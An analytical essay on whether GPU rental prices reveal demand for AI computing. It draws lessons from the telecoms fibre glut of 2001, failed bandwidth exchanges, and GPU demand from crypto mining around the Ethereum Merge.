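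Phillips draws a gloomier conclusion, that the gap between AI companies' costs and what they can charge keeps widening. Two price lines can't establish that, because they don't show how many tokens each GPU-hour produces. The largest labs also mostly pay rents they agreed to earlier, well below what a small customer pays for a B200 in November.

### What the open market cannot see

Suppose a lab has 500,000 GPUs on long contracts and keeps 400,000 of them busy. It launches a better model, and its need for computing rises 20%, to 480,000 GPUs. The lab uses its idle chips and rents no more, so the hourly price doesn't move. Demand then grows another 10%, to 528,000, and the lab needs 28,000 more GPUs from a market where customers were recently struggling to find 64. The hourly price jumps weeks or months after the launch, in response to a smaller increase in demand than the launch caused.

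Long contracts and company-owned chips could hide the effect of better models from the hourly price for a long time. Some of the extra demand never reaches Nvidia's chips. Google and Amazon run much of their AI on their own chips, the TPU and Trainium, and Anthropic uses Trainium as well as Nvidia GPUs. If Claude became more popular, it could fill many Trainium chips without changing an index of H100 rents.

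At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated from chip sales data that Nvidia's chips made up a little over 60% of the world's AI computing power, with Google's and Amazon's chips accounting for much of the rest. Nobody publishes how much of the Nvidia share is already committed, but 60% to 80% is a reasonable guess, since the four largest clouds had ordered most of Nvidia's output in advance and AI labs hold many of the other chips on multi-year contracts. If so, ordinary customers can compete for only 12% to 24% of the world's AI computing power, and published rents leave out at least three-quarters of it.

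The part that changes hands in a given month is even smaller. In November, SemiAnalysis listed roughly 900 megawatts of newly available capacity from Asian data centres and Nvidia-supported clouds, enough to power about 430,000 Blackwells. That is less than 3% of the 16.3 million AI chips that JPMorgan expected chipmakers to ship in 2026, though the share of computing power would be higher because JPMorgan's count includes weaker chips. When such a small share of the world's chips sets the price, a new export rule can move the price more than a new model does.

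Labs also keep some of their best models to themselves, at least for a while. An unreleased model that helps a lab's own researchers uses GPUs around the clock but has no release date to mark on a chart. Outsiders can learn little about such a model even when a lab lets them investigate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said the details could help rival developers speed up their own work. If the models used inside the labs are improving faster than the public ones, the capability column in the first table is incomplete too.

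### Two tiers, two signals

Dave Friedman, who writes about GPU financing, argued in early 2026 that the market had split into two tiers. In *No One Knows What the Future of AI Holds*, he attributed the fall in the H100's rent, from about $8 an hour to under $3, to the arrival of Blackwell, though the drop on its own looked like fading demand. By his figures, a B200, one of the Blackwell chips, runs models about five times as fast as an H100 and has 192 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80. He thought orders for the newest chips were a better measure of demand. Blackwell was sold out until the middle of the year, and the hyperscalers alone were waiting for 3.6 million of the chips.

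He was right to warn against reading the H100's price on its own, and DeepSeek's release is a fair example. The share price reflected guesses about the newest chips, while the H100 contract price reflected what mid-sized customers needed that quarter. But his account of the H100 was already going out of date, because its contract price had been rising since October 2025. A shortage of the newest chips was raising H100 prices too.

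The order book isn't a clean measure of demand either, because buyers who fear a shortage order early and may order more than they need. Dollar figures for the upper tier can also greatly overstate growth in chip purchases, because part of the increase may come from higher memory prices. Friedman cites an estimate by the bank RBC that higher memory prices could account for about 45% of the growth in cloud companies' 2026 investment. Without them, growth would fall from 67% to about 40%, which is still very fast.

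Friedman also hoped that a futures market would let people inside the labs trade on what they know, so that everyone else could infer it from the price. The GPU contracts that existed by November 2026 were too small for that. For the upper tier, the closest thing to a public price is how long buyers have to wait for the newest chips.

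## What the telecoms glut of 2001 shows about falling prices

Between early 2000 and early 2002, the average price of leasing a long-distance data line fell by about 70%, while internet traffic in the United States roughly quadrupled. By 2002 there had been more than 60 bankruptcies in the telecoms industry, according to Communications of the ACM. People who think AI is a bubble often cite this crash. It's also a good test of what a falling price can tell investors, because two researchers were measuring demand while most of the industry was guessing at it.

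### A growth rate that few people checked

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies raced to lay optical fibre, thin glass threads that carry data as pulses of light. Many believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. In April 1998 a US Department of Commerce report repeated that figure and credited it to UUNET, one of the largest internet carriers. In *off-topic*, a message to a network engineers' mailing list, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2010) traced the figure through a software company's white paper to UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell.

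Doubling every 100 days would multiply traffic by 12.6 in a year. Traffic did grow about that fast in 1995 and 1996, when the web was new. But Coffman and Odlyzko estimated in *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (1998) that it was growing about 100% a year, which is a single doubling. In *Growth of the Internet* (2001), they found much the same rate through the end of 2000, with an uncertainty range of 70% to 150%.

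Simple arithmetic could have shown that internet traffic was not doubling every three months. The main US research network carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. If traffic had doubled every three months after that, it would have reached 250 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000. Each of America's 150 million internet users would have been receiving 5 megabits a second, day and night, about 90 times what a dial-up modem could handle.

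Many people also believed that new capacity would fill up as soon as it opened. In May 1998 JANET, the British universities' network, doubled its link to the United States, and its operators reported brisk use of the new capacity in a press release. Coffman and Odlyzko checked the daily records and found that traffic had risen by less than a third, and that the link had gone from nearly 60% full on a typical weekday to about 35%.

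### How the glut built up

The internet was still a small part of the long-distance network in 1997. Odlyzko, in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, gives each type of traffic's share of bandwidth and its yearly growth. Continuing those rates for four years gives the last column:

| Type of traffic | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Yearly growth | Size at end of 2001 (1997 total = 100) |
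|---|---|---|---|
| Voice calls | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Companies' private data lines | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100% | | 399 |

The total grows about fourfold, which matches Odlyzko's estimate of actual demand growth. If internet traffic had doubled every 100 days, the total would have grown almost 2,500-fold.

Over the same four years, companies increased the miles of long-distance fibre in the United States about fivefold. Demand grew fourfold, so if each fibre had carried only as much as in 1997, the surplus would have been modest.

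But engineers also improved wavelength multiplexing, which sends many colours of light down one fibre, each carrying its own data. Odlyzko estimates that this multiplied what a fibre could carry by 100, so total potential capacity rose about 500-fold. He blames the crash on unrealistic business plans and says the technology "successfully met" the challenge they set.

Most of that capacity was never used. A fibre carries no data until a company "lights" it by installing lasers and other equipment. An analyst quoted in Light Reading's *Solution for the Fiber Glut* said this cost 10 to 20 times as much as the fibre itself.

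Estimates of the amount of fibre vary widely. Fordahl (2002), in *As fiber optics companies fall, analysts question if glut to blame*, reports that dozens of companies had laid nearly 40 million miles in the United States and spent about $90 billion in five years. The Christian Science Monitor's *Laying down the line* gives 78 million miles, which may include older or local cable. Both figures count each fibre separately, so a mile of cable containing 100 fibres counts as 100 miles.

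The share in use depended even more on what people counted:

| What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|
| All fibre in the ground, June 2001 | 5% active |
| US carriers' fibre, Merrill Lynch, 2001 | 35% lit |
| Fibre on 22 major US routes, the consultancy TeleChoice, 2001 | 22% lit |
| Average use of US network capacity, Merrill Lynch, March 2001 | 3% |
| The same, with backup capacity included in the calculation, April 2002 | 10.7% |

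The 5% comes from Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* and the 22% from Channel Futures (2001). *Is too much fiber not enough?* (Hardy, 2002) explains the Merrill Lynch figures. Networks need spare capacity for peak traffic, so average use had historically been only about 15%. By that standard, 10.7% use meant a fairly mild surplus.

Fibre makers went further and predicted a shortage. OFS Fitel assumed that peak traffic was ten times the average, which was 10.7% of capacity, and concluded that networks would need 107% of their capacity. Merrill Lynch thought the multiple was nearer five or six, which gives 54% to 64%. The assumed multiple therefore determined whether the same lit network was over capacity or little more than half full at its peak. TeleChoice also denied that there was a glut, and so did its client Williams Communications, which was bankrupt by 2002.

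### Why prices fell so far

Once a cable is in the ground and operating, carrying one more customer's data costs almost nothing, so a carrier with spare capacity and debts to pay will accept nearly any price. One consultant told Light Reading that a national market could support four or five large carriers, while the United States had 16 to 18, most of which connected the same big cities.

The 70% average comes from the research firm TeleGeography. A year's lease on a standard line between Los Angeles and New York cost $1.8 million in early 2000 and $200,000 two years later, a fall of 89%. The brokerage RateXchange reported that prices on the New York–London route fell by about five-sixths in 2001.

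Global Crossing, which built undersea cables and then a worldwide network, went public 18 months after its founding in March 1997. In 2001 it raised another $1 billion and declared its network "fully funded". It filed for bankruptcy 221 days later, according to Sharp (2026) in *The Ghosts of Bubbles Past*.

Global Crossing's business plan correctly assumed that traffic would roughly double each year, but the company wrongly expected rivals to struggle to get undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits. Rivals who believed the much higher growth figures got all three and built alongside it. A neocloud could likewise forecast AI demand correctly but underestimate how many other companies will build to meet it.

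WorldCom, the long-distance company that owned UUNET, had millions of existing customers, and Fordahl's report in February 2002 still listed it among the carriers protected by such customers. It filed for bankruptcy that July, after admitting that it had disguised billions of dollars of ordinary costs as investment.

### The bandwidth exchanges

The closest precedent for trading GPU-hours is the effort by some companies to turn bandwidth into a tradable commodity. In 1998, Band-X and RateXchange were matching buyers and sellers online. MIT Technology Review's *Bandwidth's New Bargaineers* reports that RateXchange hired an expert from the Kansas wheat exchange, and that Band-X installed its own switch in a building where carriers connected their networks so that it could deliver what it sold.

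The energy company Enron opened a bandwidth trading desk in December 1999. The first contract was for capacity between New York and Los Angeles, and Enron's president, Jeff Skilling, compared the bandwidth market to the oil, gas and electricity markets before their reforms (Ginty, 1999, in *Enron Opens Bandwidth Commodity Trading Service*). RateXchange offered contracts for individual months up to three months ahead and for whole years starting each quarter. According to Channel Futures' *Resale Channel*, it planned to trade only three routes, from hubs in New York, Los Angeles and London.

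For a while, bandwidth trading seemed to be taking off. Duke Energy, Dynegy and El Paso joined in, and in eWeek's *Bandwidth Traders Gleeful Amid Gloom*, traders called prices "relatively steady" despite predictions of a glut. They may have been right about the few routes they traded that month, but they earned their living from trading. Anyone who relied on them would have been badly surprised by prices over the next year or so.

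The market also depended on a handful of energy companies. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and the other energy companies stopped trading bandwidth. RateXchange, which had brokered their deals, described volume only as "quiet" (Channel Futures' *Trading Desk*). Trade groups had written a standard contract, but a RateXchange executive told Groom that it never caught on with sellers.

The glut removed much of the reason to trade. In Capacity Media's *Trading places*, an interviewee named Beckert asks why anyone would have hedged against future shortages when prices only went down. A buyer who expects a line to be cheaper next year has no reason to fix the price today. Sellers would have liked to fix it, but they needed willing buyers.

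The prices may not have revealed much about individual lines either. Band-X published daily prices for connections in London and New York, along with measures of their speed and reliability. CAIDA's *Daily prices and quality metrics for transit contracts from Band-X* summarises a statistical analysis of four months of these prices in 2002, which found that quality barely affected price. Perhaps buyers didn't care about the differences, or sellers set prices without much competition.

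GPU trading has some advantages over bandwidth trading. A line from New York to Los Angeles is useless to a customer in Chicago, but many computing jobs can run in any city, and the planned GPU futures settle in cash. GPU rents have also both risen and fallen sharply, so buyers and sellers both have risks to hedge. But if a long glut made rents fall as predictably as bandwidth prices did, AI companies would have little reason to buy futures.

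### What the price fall showed

Internet use was growing in 2001 even as bandwidth prices fell, so an investor who used those prices to measure the internet's popularity would have wrongly concluded that people were losing interest. Odlyzko estimates that US internet traffic grew from 10,000–16,000 terabytes a month at the end of 1999 to 40,000–70,000 two years later. He adds in *What caused the telecom crash* that telecoms companies' total revenue was still rising. The crash hit long-distance carriers and equipment makers, which had supplied far too much.

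The telecoms glut supports the view that overbuilding can cause a price collapse, but slowing growth in demand also pushed prices down. Many of the dot-com companies whose content had been filling the networks disappeared, and growth in some businesses' traffic slowed to a doubling every 18 to 24 months. Merrill Lynch cut its forecast of yearly growth in bandwidth demand from 85% to 50% after regulators' data showed data traffic up 48% in the year to June 2001. That was still fast growth, and it was disastrous only for companies that had borrowed on the assumption of more than 1,000%.

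Multiplexing technology also made each unit of bandwidth cheaper to supply, so prices would have fallen even without overbuilding, though probably not by 89% in two years.

Traffic is also a poor measure of value. Coffman and Odlyzko estimated that American mobile phones carried about 1,500 terabytes a month at the end of 2000, a small fraction of internet traffic. Yet mobile phone companies took in about $49 billion a year, at least twice the revenue from internet connections. People paid dozens of times more per byte for mobile calls than for internet access. Counts of AI tokens have the same weakness, since a token in a casual chat counts the same as one in a valuable piece of software.

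### How long a surplus of GPUs would last

Potential fibre capacity grew 500-fold while demand grew fourfold, so by the end of 2001 capacity was about 125 times further ahead of demand than in 1997. With demand doubling every year, catching up would take seven years:

2^7 = 128

The estimate is crude because most of that capacity still needed expensive equipment, but it roughly fits what happened next. Companies laid comparatively little fibre for most of the following decade, and the 19 million miles they installed in the United States in 2011 was the most since 2000.

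Fibre could sit unused that long because engineers designed it to last 25 or 30 years, although Hardy quotes a market researcher who thought carriers might add new cable after 10 or 15. Much of the fibre from 2000 seems never to have carried any traffic, because better fibre became available. Carriers had often buried several empty ducts beside the one they filled. They later ran the newer fibre through those, so the trenches and ducts turned out to be the most durable part of the investment.

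Even if GPUs last six years, as the more optimistic owners assume, they would not stay competitive through a seven-year glut. *The Capex Cycle* (2026) finds that expensive hardware makes up a larger share of the cost of data centres than it did in telecoms, and has a shorter life. A surplus of GPUs would therefore shrink faster than the surplus of fibre did, provided that companies stopped buying new ones. The owners would also permanently lose more of their money. *What will an AI crash look like?* (Nandlall, 2026) suggests that utilities and infrastructure funds could end up with cheap assets, and the most valuable of these would probably be buildings with power connections.

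Running a GPU costs more than running a lit fibre, so its rent can't fall as close to zero. An H100 rented for $3.11 an hour in November 2026, and electricity and upkeep cost about 36 cents an hour. A fall to that level would still be 88%, almost the same as the fall on the Los Angeles–New York line.

### What plays the part of multiplexing

Multiplexing was so damaging because it added capacity to networks that companies had already paid for. Better software does the same for existing GPUs, whereas new Nvidia chips have to be bought, and factories can make only so many. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, the gain over four years would be 81-fold, close to multiplexing's 100-fold.

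AI customers have so far used up much of the efficiency gain by moving to larger models that reason for longer. Internet users similarly moved from text to video, but that took years. Odlyzko warns in his slides that new technologies still need about a decade to spread widely, despite talk of "Internet time". If AI companies find new uses for tokens that slowly, efficiency could grow faster than demand for long enough to bankrupt a neocloud.

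### Is the demand for AI real?

Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, see demand as the main difference between the AI boom and earlier busts. They estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure is 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. Telecoms companies had no such surplus, and the largest forecasts of the time assumed a growth rate that nobody had measured since 1996.

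But the 143% covers only data centres that are already open. To pay for those that companies have committed to build over the next two years, Warren and Gildea calculate that revenue must grow 64% a year, to about 2.7 times its current level. Whether new GPUs pay off therefore depends on demand that is still a forecast, unlike today's measured demand. Gildea's study of about 200 booms that required physical construction found that roughly three in four ended in a bust.

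Measured demand can also depend on investors. The dot-coms paid for bandwidth until their funding ran out, and some start-ups now rent GPUs with venture capital.

Odlyzko identified a second error by telecoms forecasters, who applied the internet's growth rate to the whole network when the internet was a tenth of it. Someone who took the 79% rise in paid tokens on OpenRouter in November 2026 as the growth rate of all AI computing would be making the same mistake.

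### Who owes the money

The new telecoms carriers borrowed heavily, including from their suppliers. Divergent Compute's *Dark Fiber, Again* estimates that Lucent, a maker of network equipment, provided about $15 billion of financing to customers when its operations generated about $300 million in cash. Lucent booked the sales as revenue, but it had in effect bought its own equipment, so it lost money when the carriers failed.

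In *Circular Financing*, Tunguz (2025) compares this with $110 billion of financing from Nvidia, most of it a promised investment in OpenAI. Both companies funded their own customers, but Lucent's financing was much larger relative to the company. It was about 50 times Lucent's operating cash flow, while $110 billion is less than four months of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at its mid-2026 rate. But Nvidia's more recent guarantees would cost it the most when its sales were falling.

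According to *The Capex Cycle*, companies were still paying for most of the AI build-out from operating cash flow in June 2026. The largest technology companies could therefore write off a lot of idle chips and survive, but Global Crossing could not have survived a large write-off. Neoclouds are much more like the telecoms carriers. *Wall Street's AI Borrowing Binge Looks Like the Telecom Boom* (Thoelcke, 2026) finds that AI borrowing has risen fivefold since 2023, so the telecoms precedent fits a growing share of the industry.

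Lenders have already become more cautious. Parekh reported in October that worldwide AI debt issuance had dropped from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. He expects the industry to keep building, but more slowly. A slowdown forced by lenders would hurt neoclouds in the short run but leave fewer GPUs idle in 2028.

### The disagreement in late 2026

MacCarthy (2026), in *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers*, accepts that data centres are scarce now but argues that companies will build more than customers need, as they did with railways and the internet. He expects a correction large enough to damage the whole economy. The size of the boom supports that worry. By Parekh's figures, AI investment has peaked at 3.6% of US GDP, against 1.1% for the internet and telecoms and 2.2% for the railways.

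Based on his calculations in *Are we really repeating the telecoms crash with AI datacenters?*, Alderson thinks the two booms are fundamentally different. But he puts spending on fibre between 1995 and 2000 at about $2 trillion, more than 20 times the $90 billion in Fordahl's report. Even allowing for spending in the rest of the world, the $2 trillion probably includes all kinds of telecoms investment, so comparing AI spending with it will make the AI boom look smaller than it is.

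Divergent Compute suggests watching for the moment when a shortage of capacity ends and providers have to start looking for customers. Asian data centres were looking for customers in November 2026, but because a US export rule had made them lose their Chinese tenants, not because those tenants needed less computing.

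## What crypto mining shows about demand that can vanish

Before those data centres, other GPU owners had also lost their customers almost overnight. On 15 September 2022 Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency network, stopped paying people to run graphics cards for it. This work, called mining, used many of the same chips as early AI, and anyone can calculate exactly what it pays.

### A price anyone can check

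A cryptocurrency network keeps a shared record of payments. Miners' computers race to add each new batch of payments, called a block, by guessing numbers, and the winner receives newly issued coins plus fees. A miner with 1% of the network's computing power wins about 1% of the blocks. Luxor's *Hashprice* explains the usual measure of mining income, which is what a miner can expect to earn in a day from one petahash per second, or a million billion guesses a second:

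**hashprice = (new coins per day + fees) × coin price ÷ computing power of the whole network**

Luxor sells contracts based on hashprice, much as Ornn does with GPU rents. But the coin rewards, fees and mining difficulty behind hashprice are public, so outsiders can check Luxor's figures.

On 27 November 2026 the Bitcoin network had a computing power of 1,038,600 petahashes per second. It aims to produce 144 blocks a day, each with 3.125 new coins, which makes 450 coins:

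450 ÷ 1,038,600 = 0.000433 coins

With bitcoin at about $59,900, each petahash per second earned about $26 a day, and fees added another 0.6%.

If miners doubled their machines, the network would still issue 450 coins a day, because its software makes the guessing harder when blocks come too quickly, so everyone's income per unit of computing would halve. Extra machines do produce extra coins briefly, since the software adjusts only about every two weeks. In the two weeks to 27 November, miners found 154.9 blocks a day, which produced about 34 coins a day more than planned. The software then raised the difficulty by 7.61%, which cut each miner's income in coins by 7.08%, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026). Many of the extra machines were probably old ones returning, since the previous adjustment had cut the difficulty by 9.13%.

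In terms of the small model used earlier, mining has an elasticity of exactly 1, because the network pays out the same total however much computing miners supply.

This makes it easy to explain a change in hashprice. It fell from a record low of $25.93 on 29 November to $19.04 on 6 December, according to *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (Belov, 2026). The difficulty didn't change between those dates and fees are tiny, so nearly all of the 27% drop must have come from bitcoin's price. Nobody can break down a week's change in the H100's rental price this way.

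### Nvidia's hangover of 2018

Bitcoin miners had mostly switched to specialised chips by 2013, but ordinary graphics cards were still good at mining Ethereum's coin, ether. Ether rose from under $10 at the start of 2017 to nearly $800 a year later, and miners bought cards that Nvidia had designed for video games. Nvidia's gaming revenue grew 52% year on year in one quarter of 2017 and 25% in the next.

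Nvidia's filings for those two quarters didn't mention that mining was a significant cause of the growth, although investors kept asking about it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission brought a case over this, *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022). It found the filings misleading partly because Nvidia had reported sales of its special mining cards, which gave the impression that mining wasn't driving gaming sales much. Nvidia paid $5.5 million without admitting or denying the findings.

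According to the order, Nvidia also couldn't track which gaming cards went to miners. Its staff estimated the number from assumptions, and salespeople in China passed on what they believed. If Nvidia could only estimate why customers wanted its chips, an investor looking at a price chart had little hope of knowing.

When coin prices fell in 2018, shops and distributors were left with too many graphics cards. "The crypto hangover lasted longer than we expected," Jensen Huang told analysts that November (Fortune, 2018). Nvidia stopped making some parts and forecast revenue of $2.65 billion to $2.75 billion for the next quarter, when Wall Street had expected $3.4 billion (both figures are from Electronic Design's *Nvidia Trying to Deal with Oversupply of Graphics Chips*). Revenue came in at $2.21 billion, down 31% from the previous quarter and about half a billion dollars below the forecast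 Nvidia had made after noticing the problem (NVIDIA, 2019).

Mining wasn't the only cause. In a statement carried by TenLinks, Huang blamed both the leftover stock and weaker demand from ordinary customers.

### Ethereum stops paying miners

Mining came back on a larger scale in 2020. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that Ethereum miners bought at least 10% of all GPUs produced between October 2020 and March 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze* gives a rough estimate of $15 billion for their spending on GPUs. The pandemic and a worldwide chip shortage also left gamers short of cards, and Nvidia's $699 RTX 3080 sold for up to $2,400.

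Ethereum had planned for years to replace mining with a system in which people deposit coins, which needs almost no computing. It switched in September 2022, in an event known as the Merge. Many GPU owners then tried mining smaller coins. The computing power on one of them, Ethereum Classic, rose from about 50 to 308 trillion guesses a second in eight days. When six times as much computing is used to mine the same number of coins, each miner's income falls by 84% if the coin's price stays the same.

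Kiffer and colleagues converted the smaller networks' computing power into its Ethereum equivalent so they could compare them. At the peak, at least 41% of Ethereum's mining power had moved to other coins, and 12% was still mining them more than five months later. By then the reward for a given amount of computing was 87.7% lower than it had been on Ethereum. Some miners continued because they were betting on a coin, wanted the heat from their machines or believed in mining on principle.

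Nvidia's gaming revenue fell by more than half in six months:

| Quarter ending | Gaming revenue | Data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Around the end of April 2022 | about $3.6 billion | about $3.8 billion |
| 31 July 2022 | $2.04 billion | $3.81 billion |
| 30 October 2022 (includes the Merge) | $1.57 billion | $3.83 billion |

The second row comes from NVIDIA (2022), and the first is calculated from the percentage changes reported there. The third row comes from NVIDIA's *Form 8-K* (2022). Nvidia's inventory grew 71% between January and October.

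Most of the drop in gaming revenue came before the Merge. Coin prices had crashed that spring, and miners who knew Ethereum mining was about to end had little reason to buy new cards. Nvidia's sales of mining-only cards fell from $105 million in the autumn quarter of 2021 to almost nothing by July 2022, according to Jon Peddie Research. Nvidia said in November that the Merge had made GPUs less useful for mining, which may have increased second-hand sales and in turn reduced demand for some of its products, particularly the cheaper ones. Gaming demand may also have been weaker by then, so the revenue figures don't show how much of the fall was due to miners.

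Second-hand prices also fell early. One index of GPU prices dropped 40% between December 2021 and April 2022, and prices fell another 15% in May as miners sold their cards, according to Fortune (2022). If the two figures are comparable, cards had lost about half their price more than three months before the Merge. *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022) charts eBay sales and attributes the collapse to the Merge, which is probably right if that includes the effect of people expecting it.

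### How closely card prices followed ether

In June 2021, The Economist's *Crypto-miners are probably to blame for the graphics-chip shortage* found that second-hand graphics card prices moved almost in lockstep with the price of ether. Two academic studies tested the link more carefully.

Wilson (2022), in *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns*, starts from the idea of the last customer served. If the last buyer of a card is a miner, its price should depend on the ether it will earn. If the last buyer is a gamer, ether shouldn't matter. Wilson therefore expected only the cards that gave miners the most computing per dollar to follow ether, and compared four Nvidia cards over 90 days in the summer of 2021:

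| Card | Price per unit of mining speed | Change in card price when ether rose 1% |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080 | $16.97 | 0.22% |
| RTX 3060 Ti | $17.05 | 0.19% |
| RTX 3070 | $17.85 | 0.05% (not significant) |
| RTX 3090 | $19.05 | 0.08% (not significant) |

The pattern fits the theory, but the estimates are imprecise, and the gap between the RTX 3080 and the RTX 3090 could be due to chance. Daily changes in ether's price explained less than a tenth of the variation in any card's daily price changes.

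The effect is also much smaller than Wilson's model implies. In the model, a 1% rise in ether's price raises the price of a miner's card by 1%. But the model holds each card's share of the coins constant, and miners knew that a higher ether price would bring in more machines and shrink that share. They also knew that ether mining was due to end. When Wilson extended the data to December 2021, the response to a 1% rise in ether's price fell to 0.15% for the RTX 3080 and was no longer significant for the RTX 3060 Ti.

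Torres-González (2025), in *Analyzing the correlation between the cryptocurrency market and the computational market*, tracked the price of one AMD card on Amazon for a year from April 2021. A 1% rise in the price of ether was associated with a long-run rise in the card's price of about 0.3% in the United States and Germany and 0.6% in Japan, but had no significant effect on the same day. When the card's price departed from this long-run relationship, it took between one and two weeks to close most of the gap. This lag helps explain how *The Economist* could see prices moving in lockstep on a chart covering many months while Wilson found only a weak daily link.

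Both studies could use ether's price as a daily measure of miners' demand. AI demand has no equivalent, so a researcher repeating the studies with GPU rental prices would need a much cruder measure, such as model release dates.

### From mining to AI

Some miners switched their GPUs to AI work. CoreWeave began in 2017 as an Ethereum miner called Atlantic Crypto and started renting its GPUs to other customers after the slump of 2018. Hut 8 and HIVE, two large mining companies, moved their GPUs to AI and scientific computing after the Merge, though both reported heavy losses at the time. Many cards built only for mining were not reused this way. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) puts the number that owners threw away or resold in the hundreds of thousands.

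Bitcoin miners' chips can't run AI because they can do only one calculation, but miners can offer AI companies land, buildings and large power connections. Hut 8 had signed AI contracts worth $26.6 billion by mid-2026, and Core Scientific and TeraWulf had deals worth billions, according to *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026).

Belov's figures show why miners want to switch. At $19.04, one of the newest mining machines earns $5.14 a day and uses $4.37 of electricity at five cents per kilowatt-hour. An older one earns $2.28 and uses $3.31, so its owner saves money by turning it off. A megawatt of the newest machines would bring in about $515,000 a year, or $77,000 after power costs.

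The earlier estimate of 29 cents per GPU-hour for data-centre space is about $2 million a year per megawatt, and the tenant pays for the electricity. At the $35.06 hashprice of November 2025, which Harper and Farahani's *Hashprice At All Time Lows* described as a crisis for miners, a miner would have kept only about $510,000 a year per megawatt. The landlord doesn't keep all of the $2 million, though, because a building for AI servers costs far more than a shed for mining machines.

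A fall in bitcoin's price can therefore lead more miners to convert their sites to AI computing, which adds supply a year or two later and lowers GPU rents for a reason unrelated to AI. The size of the effect is unclear. Bitcoin's mining difficulty was 19.9% below its peak in late July 2026 but had risen 15% from that level by late November, so some of the machines that were offline in the summer had probably been switched off only temporarily.

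### Could AI demand vanish the same way?

Mining pays a fixed number of coins, so extra computing doesn't increase the total payout. AI produces answers, code and pictures that people can use. If demand for AI tokens is elastic, customers spend more in total as supply grows. If it is inelastic, they spend less, which leaves AI companies worse off than miners would be.

Part of the demand for AI computing does resemble mining, though. When labs train ever larger models mainly to take customers from each other, each lab's new GPUs reduce what the others earn, much as a new mining machine reduces what other miners earn. If the labs agreed to slow down, or ran short of money at the same time, that part of demand could drop quickly without users losing interest in AI. Nobody outside the labs knows how large that part is.

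A few tenants also make up much of the demand for rented GPUs. Anthropic is giving up a little under a quarter of the GPUs it rented from SpaceX, and after an initial period it can give up the rest with 90 days' notice. That is far less warning than miners had before Ethereum ended mining, and GPU owners now need longer to recover their money. On Wilson's figures, an RTX 3080 bought in summer 2021 earned back its price in about 141 days, before electricity. A $40,000 H100 rented at $3.11 an hour for 85% of the time takes more than two years to earn back its price, after running costs but before interest.

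But a departing tenant usually takes its work elsewhere. Anthropic still has to run Claude on somebody's chips, so another owner may gain the business SpaceX loses. The Merge, by contrast, ended Ethereum mining altogether, and the miners who moved to smaller coins had to share a fixed income.

The closest AI parallel to the Merge would be a large lab moving most of its work from Nvidia GPUs to other chips, such as Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Ethereum kept processing payments after the Merge in September 2022, with almost no GPUs. AI services could likewise keep growing while H100 rental prices collapsed.
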